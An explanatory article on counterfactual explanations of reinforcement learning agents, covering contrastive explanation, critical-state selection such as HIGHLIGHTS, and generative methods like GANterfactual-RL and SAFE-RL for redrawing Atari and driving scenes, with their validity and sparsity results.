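# Counterfactual states and trajectories as explanations of reinforcement learning agents

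## What does it mean to ask what an agent would have done otherwise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step, the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores that step. These agents play video games, drive simulated cars and control robots. Many use neural networks too large for anyone to read, so people who want to understand an agent can often do little but watch it. Watching shows only what the agent did in the situations that arose. A counterfactual explanation adds what it would have done if the situation, an action, or the reward it learned to collect had been different.

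Those are separate questions with separate answers, and one small agent is enough to tell them apart.

### The robot and the mud

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a robot that must deliver a package across ground with patches of mud. In the first example, the robot takes two extra steps to go around a patch it could have driven through.

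The standard way to describe such a task is as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the positions of the robot, the mud and the destination), a set of actions (here, moves to a neighbouring square), a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the robot acts, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is a full or partial sequence of states and actions.

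Lee and colleagues build the reward as a weighted sum of features. The features record whether the robot crossed mud, recharged its battery or took a step, and each has a weight, the number it adds to or takes from the reward. In their example crossing mud costs three times as much as a step. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

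The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives rewards less weight the later they arrive. Much of this field relies on the action value, or Q-value, which is based on the return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

Suppose the destination lies four squares straight ahead and mud covers the first of them. Driving straight takes four steps and crosses the mud once, for a return of −7. Stepping aside, passing the mud and stepping back takes six steps, for a return of −6. Without discounting, these are the Q-values of "forward" and "sideways", so the robot goes sideways. With a discount factor of 0.9, they become about −6.4 and −4.7. Discounting widens the gap because it reduces the penalty for the detour's extra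 steps, which come last, but not the penalty for the mud, which comes on the first step.

### Four ways to change the story

If the mud is removed, the robot drives straight. This changes the state but not the policy. Researchers usually pose the question in reverse. They name an action, here "forward", and look for the smallest change to the state that makes the robot choose it. The changed state is called a counterfactual state. There may be several, since the robot would also drive straight if there were more mud on both sides, because a detour of four extra steps carries a larger penalty than crossing the mud once.

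Someone else may keep the scene as it is and ask what would have happened if the robot had gone into the mud. "Forward" is then the counterfactual action. To answer, we force that single move and then let the robot follow its own policy again. The Q-value already summarizes the result in one number (−7), but it doesn't show where the penalties arise. The counterfactual trajectory shows that the robot gets muddy and arrives two steps sooner.

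If the package arrives late, the customer may want to know which earlier choice would have brought it on time, without having a particular moment in mind. Answering this requires searching the agent's past actions for one that, if changed, would have led to the desired outcome. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, relate such backward-looking statements to credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many past actions led to a reward. They distinguish these from "prefactual" statements, which describe what would happen if the agent acted differently from now on and could help steer it out of danger. The two kinds of statement require different techniques for an agent, though they differ only in wording for a classifier, which makes a single prediction.

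The last possibility is to change the reward weights and keep the scene and history the same. If the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two steps, the robot would drive through it. Showing this requires planning or training again, because the existing policy was derived from the old weights. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a self-driving car that fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front. The useful explanation may be that the car would have braked if safety had ranked above speed, which changing the road would not reveal.

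Their classification lists five things that could have been different (the features of the state, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, an outside event, and the social expectations placed on it) and three things that could change as a result (an action, a plan or a whole policy), which makes fifteen kinds of counterfactual. Because the agent's action is always among the results, the classification leaves out questions about what a different action would have led to, though people who watch agents do ask them.

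### "Why not?" and the smallest change

The idea comes partly from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The finding he listed first is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. "She was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than switching on the air conditioning, since heat would be a reason to do either. Similarly, "there was mud ahead" explains why the robot did not go straight, but not why it passed on the left rather than the right.

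Miller distinguishes foils from counterfactuals, which are easy to confuse. A foil is an outcome that did not occur, such as the robot driving straight. A counterfactual, in the causal sense, removes a cause, as when we suppose there is no mud. A counterfactual state combines the two, since it is the changed cause under which the foil would have happened.

Contrast also shortens explanations. To explain why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider, one can mention the six legs and leave out the eyes, wings and sting. More precisely, according to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), an explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to name something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart among the events behind Q's failure to occur. Miller complains that most AI systems that answer "why not?" questions miss this advantage, because they give two complete explanations and leave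 the person to find the difference.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people do think this way. In a study by Gerstenberg and colleagues that Miller reports, participants judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate, and eye-tracking showed that they traced the path the ball would have taken without the collision. User studies of software that adapts to its surroundings also found that "why not?" questions were common. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that some explanations are not contrastive, because a plain question about a fact, asked from curiosity, has no hidden foil and is answered by an unbroken chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that another philosopher, Ruben, thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle the contrast perfectly well. This disagreement matters little here, because someone who expected the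 robot to go straight and saw it turn already has a foil.

The other parent is work on classifiers, programs that sort an input into a category such as "grant" or "refuse". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted something that a refused loan applicant could use without having to understand the model. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the bank would have said yes at £45,000. The ideal explanation, on their account, describes the closest possible world in which the decision comes out differently. They find it by solving

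$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f the trained model and y′ the output one would like to see. The first term penalises an output that misses y′, the second penalises distance from the original. The procedure is training turned inside out. In training, the data stand still and the model's weights move; here the weights stand still and the input moves. The number λ, which sets how much the output matters, rises round by round until x′ comes close enough to the target.

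The result depends heavily on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to give solutions that alter only a few features. The counterfactual also has to be possible, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that. When they used plain squared distances on data about law students, the method returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data code only as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one of the resulting students had a grade average of −1.6. A related problem arises with images, where essentially the same computation produces "adversarial" pictures that look unchanged to a person but flip the classifier's answer.

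Three measures of quality grew out of this work, and they recur throughout the literature on agents:

- **Validity** is the share of generated counterfactuals that really produce the intended change. If a method proposes a scene in which the robot supposedly drives straight, one puts the robot there and checks.
- **Proximity** is how close the counterfactual is to the original. Gajcin and Dusparic found no agreed way to measure it, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.
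- **Sparsity** is how few features the counterfactual changes. Some papers count the features changed, so that low is good, and others the features left alone, so that high is good.

Proximity and sparsity can conflict. Moving every patch of mud slightly may be a smaller total change than removing one patch, but a person will understand the removal much sooner.

### Why an agent is not just another classifier

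At first glance, a policy is a classifier that takes in a state and outputs an action. Gajcin and Dusparic agree, and note that other explanation methods were adapted from classifiers to agents without much trouble, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision. A method like that of Wachter and colleagues will also run on a policy, but it is difficult to say what the result explains.

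It is often more useful to explain a course of action than a single action. A passenger in a self-driving car may well ask why the car took one road instead of another, but will hardly ask why the steering angle changed by a degree. The reason for an action may also lie outside the visible scene. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a robot taxi that takes a long route because it is on its way to collect a second passenger. Altering the streets one by one would not reveal this reason. A more helpful explanation is that the taxi would have taken the short route if it had only the present passenger to deliver. The cause can also lie in the past. In their grid world, an agent moves right because it earlier picked up a blue key and the blue lock is on the right. If the state records which key the agent holds, however, the state alone determines the move, and the past explains only how the agent reached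 that state. That history is still worth knowing, and a counterfactual about the present state cannot provide it.

Because of chance, the same action from the same state may lead to different outcomes, so "what would have happened" has several possible answers. A short path to the counterfactual may also be unreliable, and Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that methods should look for paths that are reliable as well as short.

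A classifier comes with a training set, which Wachter and colleagues use to scale their distance and which later methods also use as the standard of what is realistic. An agent learns by interacting with its environment and has no such labelled set. We can run the policy and record the states it visits as a substitute, but this works only if the counterfactual changes nothing except the state's features. It doesn't work for a counterfactual about goals, because an agent that pursues goal A leaves no record of how it would behave if it pursued goal B.

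An objection about time has shaped most later work. In AIhub's interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin points out that two states can have similar features but be many actions apart. In her chess example, someone asks in what position a certain move would have been best, and a method designed for classifiers returns a board that looks very like the current one but can't be reached from it by any sequence of legal moves. The answer does very well on feature distance but fails on reachability, which is the number of actions it takes to get from the original state to the counterfactual one.

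How much it matters whether a counterfactual state is reachable depends on what the explanation is for. Gajcin and Dusparic seem to rely on the loan applicant example more than they need to. They value counterfactuals as advice, which is worthless if nobody can follow it. But Wachter and colleagues listed understanding a decision as a separate aim from changing the next one. A player who wants to know what a chess program responds to might learn something from an unreachable position, as long as the program's response to it is typical of how it plays.

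In one respect, counterfactuals are easier to produce for agents than for classifiers. A classifier's counterfactual may require someone to earn a master's degree without getting any older, because nothing in the method links education to age. An agent's environment has its rules built in, so any state reached through legal actions obeys them. Even so, few researchers had worked on counterfactual explanations for agents when Gajcin and Dusparic wrote. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers with a cut-off in 2024, still describes such explanations as under-represented in the field, but cites Gajcin and Dusparic for the claim.

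### Which states to show

An agent may pass through thousands of states, too many for a person to review a counterfactual for each, so only some can be shown. A common choice is critical states, in which the agent strongly prefers one action. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) focuses on these states. Lee and colleagues note that methods of this kind select states either by entropy, which is low when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, or by differences between Q-values.

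HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, uses the Q-values. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action available in it:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit. This state is important because driving past the exit would mean a long detour. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a procedure in which the agent runs in simulation while the program keeps a summary of important states. Whenever a new state is more important than the least important one in the summary, the program replaces the old state with the new one and a short clip of the states and actions around it.

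Used alone, this method fills the summary with near-copies of one dramatic moment. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. A less important scene can then stay in the summary because nothing else resembles it. Amir and Amir report that people assessed agents better with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with baseline ones, and better still with the diverse variant. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) used a version with a fixed similarity threshold to choose 10 game states to stand in for 1,000 when tuning its methods. At the best of nine thresholds, the ranking from the 10 states correlated at 0.96 with the ranking from all 1,000. This is good evidence that a few states can represent many in a computation, but not that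 they can do so for a human viewer.

A state can be important in this sense without being instructive. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computed the same score for a small version of Pac-Man and found high values where Pac-Man is right beside the food. Eating it or turning away makes a large difference, but few people need an explanation of why he eats it. Gajcin and Dusparic add that the score is sensitive to the number of actions and relies on the agent's own Q-values, which are only estimates. The delivery robot shows another weakness. On the square before the mud, its best move has a value of −6 and its worst, a step backwards, −8. With the mud cleared, the values on that square are −4 and −6. The importance is 2 in both cases, so HIGHLIGHTS does not favour the scene with the mud, even though it is the only one of the two in which the robot's choice reveals anything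 about mud.

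## How can a generative model redraw a scene so that the agent acts differently?

Once someone has picked a moment in the agent's play and named an action, a program has to produce the altered scene. This is hard for an agent that sees pixels, because almost no combination of pixel values forms a scene from the game. Methods built for classifiers tend to produce images that don't belong to the game. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried one such method on Atari games. Even after a long search for good settings, it returned either the original frame or a frame covered in "snow". Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the agent's network strongly favoured one action. The result looked nothing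 like the game, even with the usual techniques for keeping such images smooth.

One could look up a real frame instead. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) stored 25 million steps of an agent's play and, for a given frame, retrieved the most similar one in which the agent took a different action. The retrieved frame is realistic, but it often differs too much from the original. Sometimes it had an extra alien on the far side of the screen, and sometimes the game had restarted. Both groups therefore turned to generative models, which learn from many frames to produce new ones that resemble them.

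### Searching among plausible scenes

Rupprecht and colleagues' method is the simpler of the two, and it doesn't have to preserve an original scene. They train a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each frame into a code of 100 numbers and a decoder network turns a code back into a frame. Training also keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution decodes into something like a game frame. They can then search codes instead of pixels for a revealing scene.

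The training loss for a frame s has three parts:

$$L(s) = L_p(s) + \eta\, L_a(s) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(s),\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

L_p is the squared difference between the frame and its reconstruction, with more weight on the pixels that most affect the agent's output. Without that weighting, the ball in Pong is so small that it barely affects the loss, and the decoder leaves it out. L_a is the squared difference between the agent's outputs on the real frame and on the reconstruction. KL measures how far the encoder's output f(s) differs from the bell-shaped distribution.

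To test what each part of the loss contributes, Rupprecht and colleagues had the agent play using only reconstructed frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14 on real frames, −8 on reconstructions from an ordinary variational autoencoder, 4 with the weighted pixels alone and 14 with the full loss. In Q\*bert, a game of hopping around a pyramid, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the full loss. Those reconstructions must lack something the agent relies on, and pictures generated by the same decoder may lack it too.

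After training, the program looks for a code x that minimizes

$$E(x) = T\big(\pi(g(x,z))\big) + \alpha R(x)$$

where g is the decoder, z is random noise, T is a target that the user sets and R again penalises codes far from the bell-shaped distribution. The target may be a high Q-value for one action, such as braking. It may also be a low value for the best available action, which yields scenes with no good way out, or a wide gap between the best and worst actions. That gap is what HIGHLIGHTS uses to rank the frames an agent has visited, but here the program draws a new frame instead of choosing an old one.

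In Seaquest the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. When Rupprecht and colleagues generated scenes in which the agent valued moving up, many showed an almost empty oxygen meter, but so did many of the scenes generated for every other action. They therefore suspected that the agent had not learned to surface when oxygen was low. They watched it play and found that it died mostly from running out of air.

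A second agent drove a simulated car in a town where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. The method generated scenes in which the agent expected a low return, and these showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a person about to be hit. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that the agent did not recognise this danger, and when they moved it to a town where pedestrians looked at their phones, it ran people over. The generated scenes alone could not show that the agent had this flaw, because the decoder had also learned from the town of careful pedestrians and might have been unable to draw a collision whatever the agent expected.

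In 73% of the generated driving scenes, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the nearest training frame. This is evidence that the scenes were not copies, but not that they were realistic, because an impossible scene could differ just as much.

These pictures show only the kind of situation in which an agent favours an action. A counterfactual state shows what would have to change in the current situation for the agent to act differently.

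### Olson and colleagues' generator

Olson and colleagues' method, presented in 2019 and developed in 2021, starts from a given frame. The agent is a neural network that takes the four most recent frames as input. The method splits this network just before its last layer. The front part, A, turns the input, s, into a vector of 256 numbers, z = A(s). The last layer, π, turns z into a probability for each action. z must therefore contain all the information about the scene that affects the agent's choice.

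An encoder E compresses the current frame into just 16 numbers, and a generator G redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The plan is to keep E(s) fixed, alter the probabilities and see what G draws. Both networks learn to reproduce the frames s in a data set X:

$$L_{AE} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} \big\lVert G\big(E(s),\, \pi(A(s))\big) - s \big\rVert_2^2$$

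This loss alone is not enough. E(s) can carry all the information needed to redraw the frame, in which case G learns to do without the probabilities and altering them changes nothing. So Olson and colleagues remove from E(s) whatever reveals the action. They add a discriminator D, a network that learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from E(s), while E learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible:

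$$L_D = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} \big\lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(A(s)) \big\rVert_2^2 \qquad L_{Adv} = -\frac{\lambda}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} H\big(D(E(s))\big)$$

H is entropy, which is highest when all actions look equally likely. If training succeeds, E(s) holds the parts of the scene that are unrelated to the choice of action, and G has to get the rest from the probabilities. The idea comes from earlier work on photographs, in which a network encoded a flower's shape and background without its colour and could then redraw it in another colour.

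The number λ sets how strongly training removes action information and affects how much the pictures change. The changes are almost invisible when λ is low, and the frames become distorted when it is high. Olson and colleagues used 20 in 2019 and 50 for most agents in 2021, but they chose 100 for a deliberately faulty agent so that its changes would be easy to see. The size of the change therefore depends on the experimenter's setting as well as on the agent, which weakens any claim to have found the smallest change.

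Small objects such as bullets could also disappear from the redrawn scene, because tiny errors across many background pixels together added more to the loss than a missing bullet did. The loss therefore ignored any pixel already within about 2 of its correct value on a scale of 0 to 255.

It remains to choose the new action probabilities. Setting the desired action a′ to 1 and the others to 0 would give G an input unlike those the agent produces, and Olson and colleagues warn that the pictures could then be unrealistic. They look instead for a plausible internal state of the agent that leads to a′. Searching directly among the vectors z is risky because there are gaps between the values that occur in play. They therefore train a Wasserstein autoencoder, another encoder and decoder pair, which maps z to a more compact space of 128 numbers where neighbouring points are meant to stand for similar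 states:

$$L_{WAE} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{s \in X} \big\lVert D_W(E_W(z)) - z \big\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{MMD}$$

The squared error trains the decoder D_W to recover z from the code. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions and is used to spread the codes without gaps. As a check, Olson and colleagues had the agent act on the decoded vectors instead of the originals, and its average score stayed the same.

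In this space, gradient descent, which improves a solution by small steps, finds the new point:

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w}\; \big\lVert z_w - E_W(A(s)) \big\rVert_2^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_W(z_w),\, a')\big)$$

The squared distance keeps the point near the original state, and the logarithm falls as a′ becomes more probable. Raising the probability of a′ from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the logarithm by about 0.69, so the move lowers the total only if it adds less than that to the squared distance. Olson and colleagues first required a′ to become the agent's preferred action. The formula above only favors making a′ more probable, so the search can stop before a′ becomes the preferred action or continue well past that point.

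The program then decodes the new point, gets the action probabilities and passes them to G with the unchanged E(s). G generates the counterfactual state.

Olson and colleagues removed or rewired parts of this system in ten experiments, and most of the variants drew worse pictures or changed nothing. One of the two that worked gave G the Wasserstein code as an additional input. Olson and colleagues found no difference in quality but preferred their own simpler design. The other left out the Wasserstein autoencoder and set the probability of a′ to 1.01 times that of the agent's own action before rescaling. They reported the same image quality and a "small, but meaningful" change, but object that such hand-set probabilities may not represent what the agent does. That worry is reasonable, but it leaves the most elaborate part of the method supported by an argument, since including it did not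 improve image quality.

### What the pictures get wrong

The method's best scenes are easy to read. In Space Invaders, removing one alien changes the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". In Q\*bert, the character hops up and to the left when the square on the other side has already changed colour. In Seaquest, when a new enemy appears behind the submarine, the agent turns round to fire.

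Another Seaquest picture contains two submarines, although no training frame did. Olson and colleagues describe this as the generator's best prediction from its inputs. The squared error in the training loss helps explain the second submarine. If the new action probabilities fit a submarine in either of two places, the picture with the smallest expected error is a blend that shows something in both. Saulières gives an example of the opposite fault, in which Ms Pacman is missing from a frame meant to explain why the agent would move left. Olson and colleagues also report that shots in Space Invaders sometimes vanish, despite their measures to protect small objects.

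Blur is a minor problem, but a missing object can mislead. Someone who sees that a bullet has gone will conclude that the agent would have acted differently without it. But the generator may have failed to draw the bullet, and the viewer can't tell this from the picture. Participants in Olson and colleagues' study rated the pictures somewhat less realistic than real frames, but realism ratings don't reveal this kind of error either, because a frame with one bullet fewer looks normal.

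The obvious test of a generated picture is to show it to the agent and check whether the agent takes the named action, a′. If it doesn't, the picture is not a counterfactual state. Olson and colleagues argue against using the probability of a′ as a measure of quality, because it can be high for adversarial pictures and for pictures that no human would take for the game. They are right that a picture can pass the test without being a good explanation.

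### Treating actions as image styles

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, ran that test and proposed a simpler generator. They borrow from image translation, in which a network might turn a horse in a photograph into a zebra without changing the background. They treat each action as a class of images, so that all frames in which Pacman goes left form one class, and the generator learns to translate frames from any class into any other. They use StarGAN, an existing design that handles many classes with a single generator G.

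StarGAN is a generative adversarial network, which means that the generator trains against a discriminator that tries to tell its images from real ones. The discriminator here has two outputs. D_src scores how real a frame looks, and D_cls predicts which action the agent takes in it. The adversarial loss uses the realism score:

$$L_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{src}(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\big[D_{src}(G(s,a'))\big] - \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\big[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{s}} D_{src}(\hat{s}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

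The discriminator learns to raise this quantity by scoring real frames high and generated frames low. The generator learns to lower it by drawing frames that score high. The last part keeps the score from changing too steeply between real and generated frames, which makes training more stable.

Two classification losses link the pictures to actions:

$$L_{cls}^{a} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)\big] \qquad L_{cls}^{a'} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\big[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))\big]$$

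The loss on the left trains the discriminator to predict the agent's action from real frames, and the loss on the right trains the generator to draw frames that the discriminator assigns to a′. The method requires only recordings of the agent's play, not access to its internals, and Huber and colleagues apply it to agents trained with three different algorithms. However, the generator learns to satisfy D_cls, which only approximates the agent.

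The reconstruction loss translates each frame to the new action and back again:

$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,a'}\big[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),\,a) \rVert_1\big]$$

A loss with ten times the weight of the classification loss penalizes the generator when the round trip does not restore the original. This loss is meant to keep everything irrelevant to the action unchanged. It does so indirectly, because it measures what the round trip loses and not how much the first translation changes, so it would not penalize a large but reversible change.

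Huber and colleagues put as much effort into the data, because an agent's recorded play is repetitive. Successive frames are nearly identical, a well-trained agent follows the same few routes, and some actions are rare. To add variety, they replace one move in five with a random one, but they leave out the frames in which the random move occurred because the policy didn't choose it. They then delete duplicates and discard frames of common actions until all actions are equally frequent. Of the 400,000 frames per agent, this left about 230,000 and 277,000 for two of their Pacman agents but only about 41,000 for the third.

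### How often the agent agrees

The comparison covers three Pacman agents, trained with different rewards, and two Space Invaders agents. The first Pacman agent learned from the normal game score, in which blue ghosts are worth most, the second earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. The Space Invaders agents come from Olson and colleagues, and one is normal while the other cannot see its own ship. Higher scores are better for both validity and sparsity. Huber and colleagues define sparsity as the share of pixel values left unchanged.

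| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, 2021 method | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, blue ghosts | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Pacman, power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pacman, survival | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, faulty | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

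Proximity (higher is again better) ranged from 0.995 to 0.998 for GANterfactual-RL and from 0.992 to 0.995 for the older method. The scores are close because most of an Atari screen never changes. For the blue-ghost agent, they correspond to an average change per colour value, on the 0 to 255 scale, of about 0.8 with GANterfactual-RL and 2.0 with the older method. GANterfactual-RL was also faster. It generates a picture in a single pass, which takes about 0.01 seconds, while the older method's gradient descent took between 0.02 and 6 seconds on average, depending on the agent.

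Huber and colleagues point out that 46% to 70% is better than it sounds, because the agents choose among five or six actions rather than two. An agent that picked at random would match the named action 20% of the time with the five Pacman actions and 17% of the time with the six in Space Invaders. For four of the five agents, the older 2021 method did little or no better than that.

Huber and colleagues suggest two reasons. The older method uses the agent's actions only to train its compressed codes, so nothing ensures that the final pixels make the agent act as intended. It also focuses on removing action information from those codes. This focus may explain why people could use its pictures to spot a faulty agent even though most of the pictures were invalid. The fault is easier to spot if the object the agent can't see never moves, whatever the agent would do in the altered scene.

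Huber and colleagues tested the effect of cleaning the data on only one agent, the blue-ghost agent. Without cleaning, its validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its sparsity from 0.73 to 0.50. They did not fully clean the Space Invaders data, to keep it comparable with the earlier work, yet validity was highest there. So cleaning is not the main reason the method works better for some agents than others. The survival agent had by far the smallest data set after cleaning and also the lowest validity, though this may be a coincidence.

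A validity of 0.59 means that about two pictures in five do not show what their captions claim. Huber and colleagues illustrate their method with a Pacman who takes a roundabout route to a pill. In the altered scene a ghost is gone and the caption says that Pacman would now go straight to the pill, so the viewer infers that he was avoiding the ghost. If the agent would still take the roundabout route in that scene, the viewer has learned something false. Assuming that errors are independent, the chance that five such pictures are all correct is about 7%, and the viewer cannot tell from the screen which ones are wrong. A program could run every picture through the agent and discard the failures with little computation, but roughly half of the questions people ask would then go unanswered.

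### A still picture of a moving game

The test may cause part of the problem. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together, because a single frame of Pong, for example, doesn't show whether the ball is approaching the paddle or leaving it. Huber and colleagues generate only the most recent frame because people find it easier to read. To test it, they give the agent a stack of four copies, in which nothing moves. Olson and colleagues' generator also draws only the current frame.

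The training data have the same mismatch. Each frame is labeled with the action that the agent chose after seeing four different frames, and the agent might choose another action if it saw that frame four times. Some of the failures in the table could therefore come from repeating the frame rather than from the generated image. A useful baseline would be how often the agent still chooses the original action when it sees a real frame copied four times.

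Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, avoid the problem by generating all four frames, plus a colour version of the latest one for the viewer. They also change how the generator learns. Like Huber and colleagues they translate between actions, but the classification loss comes from the agent itself:

$$L_{cls} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\big[-\log \pi(a' \mid s')\big]$$

where s′ is the generated state. The generator therefore learns from the agent's own response and not from an approximation of it. In exchange, the method needs access to the agent's network.

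It needs that access for another reason too. Before generating anything, the program computes a saliency map m, whose values between 0 and 1 are higher for more influential pixels. A further loss penalises changes to the rest:

$$L_{fuse} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\big[\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1\big]$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the penalty for a change is small where m is near 1 and equals the full size of the change where m is near 0. The generator also predicts the saliency map of its own altered scene and is penalized for errors in that prediction.

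In one of their driving tests, Samadi and colleagues ran the generator with and without each of these two losses. Without either loss, validity was 77% and the generator altered 78% of the pixels. The penalty on changes outside the salient areas alone cut the share of altered pixels to 55% but raised validity only to 81%. Saliency prediction alone raised validity to 95% but left the share of altered pixels at 77%. With both losses, validity reached 100% and the generator altered 58% of the pixels.

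They then compared all three methods on agents trained with three algorithms in each of five environments. The table shows the range of validity across the three agents, in per cent.

| Environment | SAFE-RL | GANterfactual-RL | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 99–100 | 74–78 | 81–100 |
| Roundabout driving | 60–100 | 28–82 | training failed |
| Pong | 94–100 | 66–85 | 71–96 |
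| Space Invaders | 46–57 | 30–35 | 71–100 |
| Ms Pacman | 39–43 | 25–41 | 76–100 |

The last two rows conflict with the results of Huber and colleagues, who found validity of 17% to 28% for the 2021 method in the same two games. The figures are not directly comparable, because Samadi and colleagues trained different agents and searched for the best settings, while Huber and colleagues kept the published ones. Samadi and colleagues also looked at the pictures and found that the 2021 method was drawing the same scenes repeatedly. A generator can reach perfect validity by memorizing one scene for each action and returning it whatever the original looked like, so high validity means little unless the picture still shows the scene that the person asked about. This failure shows up in proximity, which Samadi and colleagues measure as the average pixel change, so lower is better. In Ms Pacman it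 was between 16 and 18 for the 2021 method, 3 to 6 for GANterfactual-RL and under 2 for SAFE-RL.

Proximity can be misleading in the same way. On the roundabout, GANterfactual-RL had by far the best proximity, under 0.1, but on average it altered every pixel by a tiny amount. Samadi and colleagues also found that some cars had faded or left the road.

SAFE-RL gets near-perfect results in Pong and in the driving scenes, where each vehicle is a plain coloured box. In Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, about half or more of its pictures fail. Even where it does well, Samadi and colleagues describe the gain in visual realism over the older methods as marginal. They ran no user study and relied on earlier ones to argue that their pictures would help people.

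One of their examples suggests how useful a complete set of pictures could be. An agent on a motorway accelerates, and the method draws a scene for each of the other actions. To make the agent change to the left lane, the generator places cars in front and to the right. To make it change to the right lane, the cars go in front and to the left, and to make it slow down, they go on all sides. Samadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy is rational. This is encouraging, but the method draws only one scene for each action, and the agent may also brake in scenes that make no sense and that the generator did not need to draw.

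Samadi and colleagues use the saliency map to specify where changes may occur, so errors in the map carry over into the explanation. If the agent reacts to something the map misses, the penalty discourages the generator from changing the real cause of the agent's action. Olson and colleagues had already cited findings that some saliency methods produce the same map after the network's parameters have been randomized, and that such maps can lead people to wrong conclusions about an agent.

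### Generators since 2024

When SAFE-RL appeared in April 2024, Samadi and colleagues knew of only two earlier methods that generated counterfactual states for agents with visual input, one by Olson and colleagues and one by Huber and colleagues. A year later, Saulières's survey lists five methods that use counterfactual states, across all kinds of agents. The older generators are still in use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) includes GANterfactual-RL in a software library and extends it to agents whose input is not an image.

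Newer work uses world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains such a model to predict backwards. The user names the action that the agent should have taken, which implies a different next state. A reverse model, trained on the agent's recorded transitions in reverse order, uses that next state and the named action to predict and draw the state that would have come before. The method builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model as it trains. The picture has to lead to a particular next state, a requirement the earlier generators do not have. But the reverse model learns only what tends to precede an action, so one would still have to show the picture to the agent to find out whether it would choose that action there.

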